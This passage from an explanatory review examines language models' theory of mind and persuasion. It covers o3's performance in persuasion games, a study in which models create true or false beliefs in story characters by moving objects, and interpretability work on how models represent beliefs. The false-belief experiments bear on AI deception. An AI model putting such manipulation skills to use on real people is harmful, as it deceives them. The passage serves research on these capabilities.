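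Moore and colleagues also propose that people and o3 have different kinds of theory of mind. They suggest that people represent beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on associations between situations and strategies that tend to work. The results fit this account but don't establish it. They acknowledge that o3 might instead be bad at planning over several steps or at keeping track of what it doesn't know. It might also cope badly with a partner that breaks the normal rules of conversation, since its training text comes mostly from people who cooperate. Its partner here was a program that answers any message without a question or fact with a stock line about being perfectly rational, which no human listener would do.

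The revealed condition doesn't settle the question either. In the worked game, a persuader who could see the target's mind would win by mentioning whatever the target would like about A and whatever it would dislike about C. The researchers could call this association, because it doesn't require simulating what the target will do next. But it works only if the persuader takes account of what the target wants and already knows, which o3 did in most of its revealed games.

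We should judge people's success by the same standard. In the 2025 study, people asked about all of the target's knowledge and preferences nearly as often when the answers were already on their screens as when they were not. Some may have asked out of a useful habit, because negotiations normally start that way, rather than as part of a plan. But they asked more questions in total when they needed the answers, an average of 6.1 per game against 3.4, so habit is unlikely to explain everything.

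Moore and colleagues expect people to do better than o3 at persuading listeners who are motivated to think carefully, because such listeners should respond less to rhetoric and more to arguments that fit what they believe. They did not test this prediction, which could help distinguish between the accounts above. Both o1-preview and o3 predate many current models, so their failures in the hidden condition may not carry over to newer ones.

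### Changing beliefs by acting

Ann changed Ben's beliefs mostly by what she did to the lamp, not by talking. Slater, Mecattaf and Cheke (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested language models on this kind of influence. They told each model what certain characters should end up believing, and the model had to bring this about by moving objects or sending characters into rooms. The model wasn't talking to anyone, so it couldn't succeed through rhetoric.

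All the models did better when the goal was a true belief than when it was a false one, and so did people. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for efforts to make AI systems safe, but it may only show that false beliefs take more steps to create. A model can give Sally a true belief about her marble by putting it in the basket while she watches, but to give her a false one it must then send her out of the room, move the marble and keep her from coming back too soon. People show the same gap, which makes this explanation plausible. If it is right, the gap should narrow as models get better at planning, however inclined they are to deceive. Prolific (2026), a company that recruits research participants and collaborated on the study, argues that researchers should track the gap as models improve, using tests that require the models to act.

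### Beliefs inside the models

Researchers can also look for representations of belief inside a model. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang, 2024) showed that a linear classifier could read from a model's internal activity whether a belief was true from a character's point of view and whether it was true given everything in the story. Altering that activity sharply changed the model's answers to theory-of-mind questions, so the representations helped produce those answers.

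*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) describes how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks characters' beliefs in short stories. In each story, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and may or may not see what the other does. The model marks each character, container and drink by its order of appearance, and stores the marks for each matching set together. When asked what Bob thinks is in the bottle, the model uses the marks for Bob and the bottle to find the drink's mark, then uses that mark to retrieve the word for the drink. If the story says that one character can see the other, the model also adds the observed character's actions to what the observer believes. The researchers tested this account by swapping pieces of the model's internal activity between stories and checking whether its answers changed as predicted.

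This is better evidence than a correct answer alone, because it shows that the model tracks who knows what and uses the result. It counts against the idea that language models don't represent other people's beliefs. But the model uses this mechanism to answer questions about a story that has already happened. The mechanism doesn't represent how a belief leads to an action or what someone could do to change that belief, and planning requires both.

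### Single effects and causal structure

The characters in Slater and colleagues' work have beliefs about where objects and people are, and those in Prakash and colleagues' work have beliefs about what is in a cup. Both are like Sally's belief about her marble. MindGames comes closer to Ben's mistake about the lamp, because its target lacks facts about what each proposal would cause. The target counts an unknown effect as zero, so it behaves like someone who believes that the effect doesn't exist.

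But these causal beliefs are very simple. Every arrow runs directly from a proposal to one of three outcomes, and the persuader can fill any gap in the target's knowledge with one sentence. The target never mistakes an effect for a cause or doubts what it hears. o3's story about reefs and moorings did describe a chain of causes, but the researchers recorded only which proposal the person chose, not how the person came to believe it would work.

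A test of causal structure would need a target more like the dieter who confused cause and effect between his health and the chemical in his blood. He already has accurate figures, so supplying a missing one wouldn't help. A persuader would have to find out which he thinks causes the other, then point to the evidence against that belief in his own records. None of these tests requires a language model to do this.
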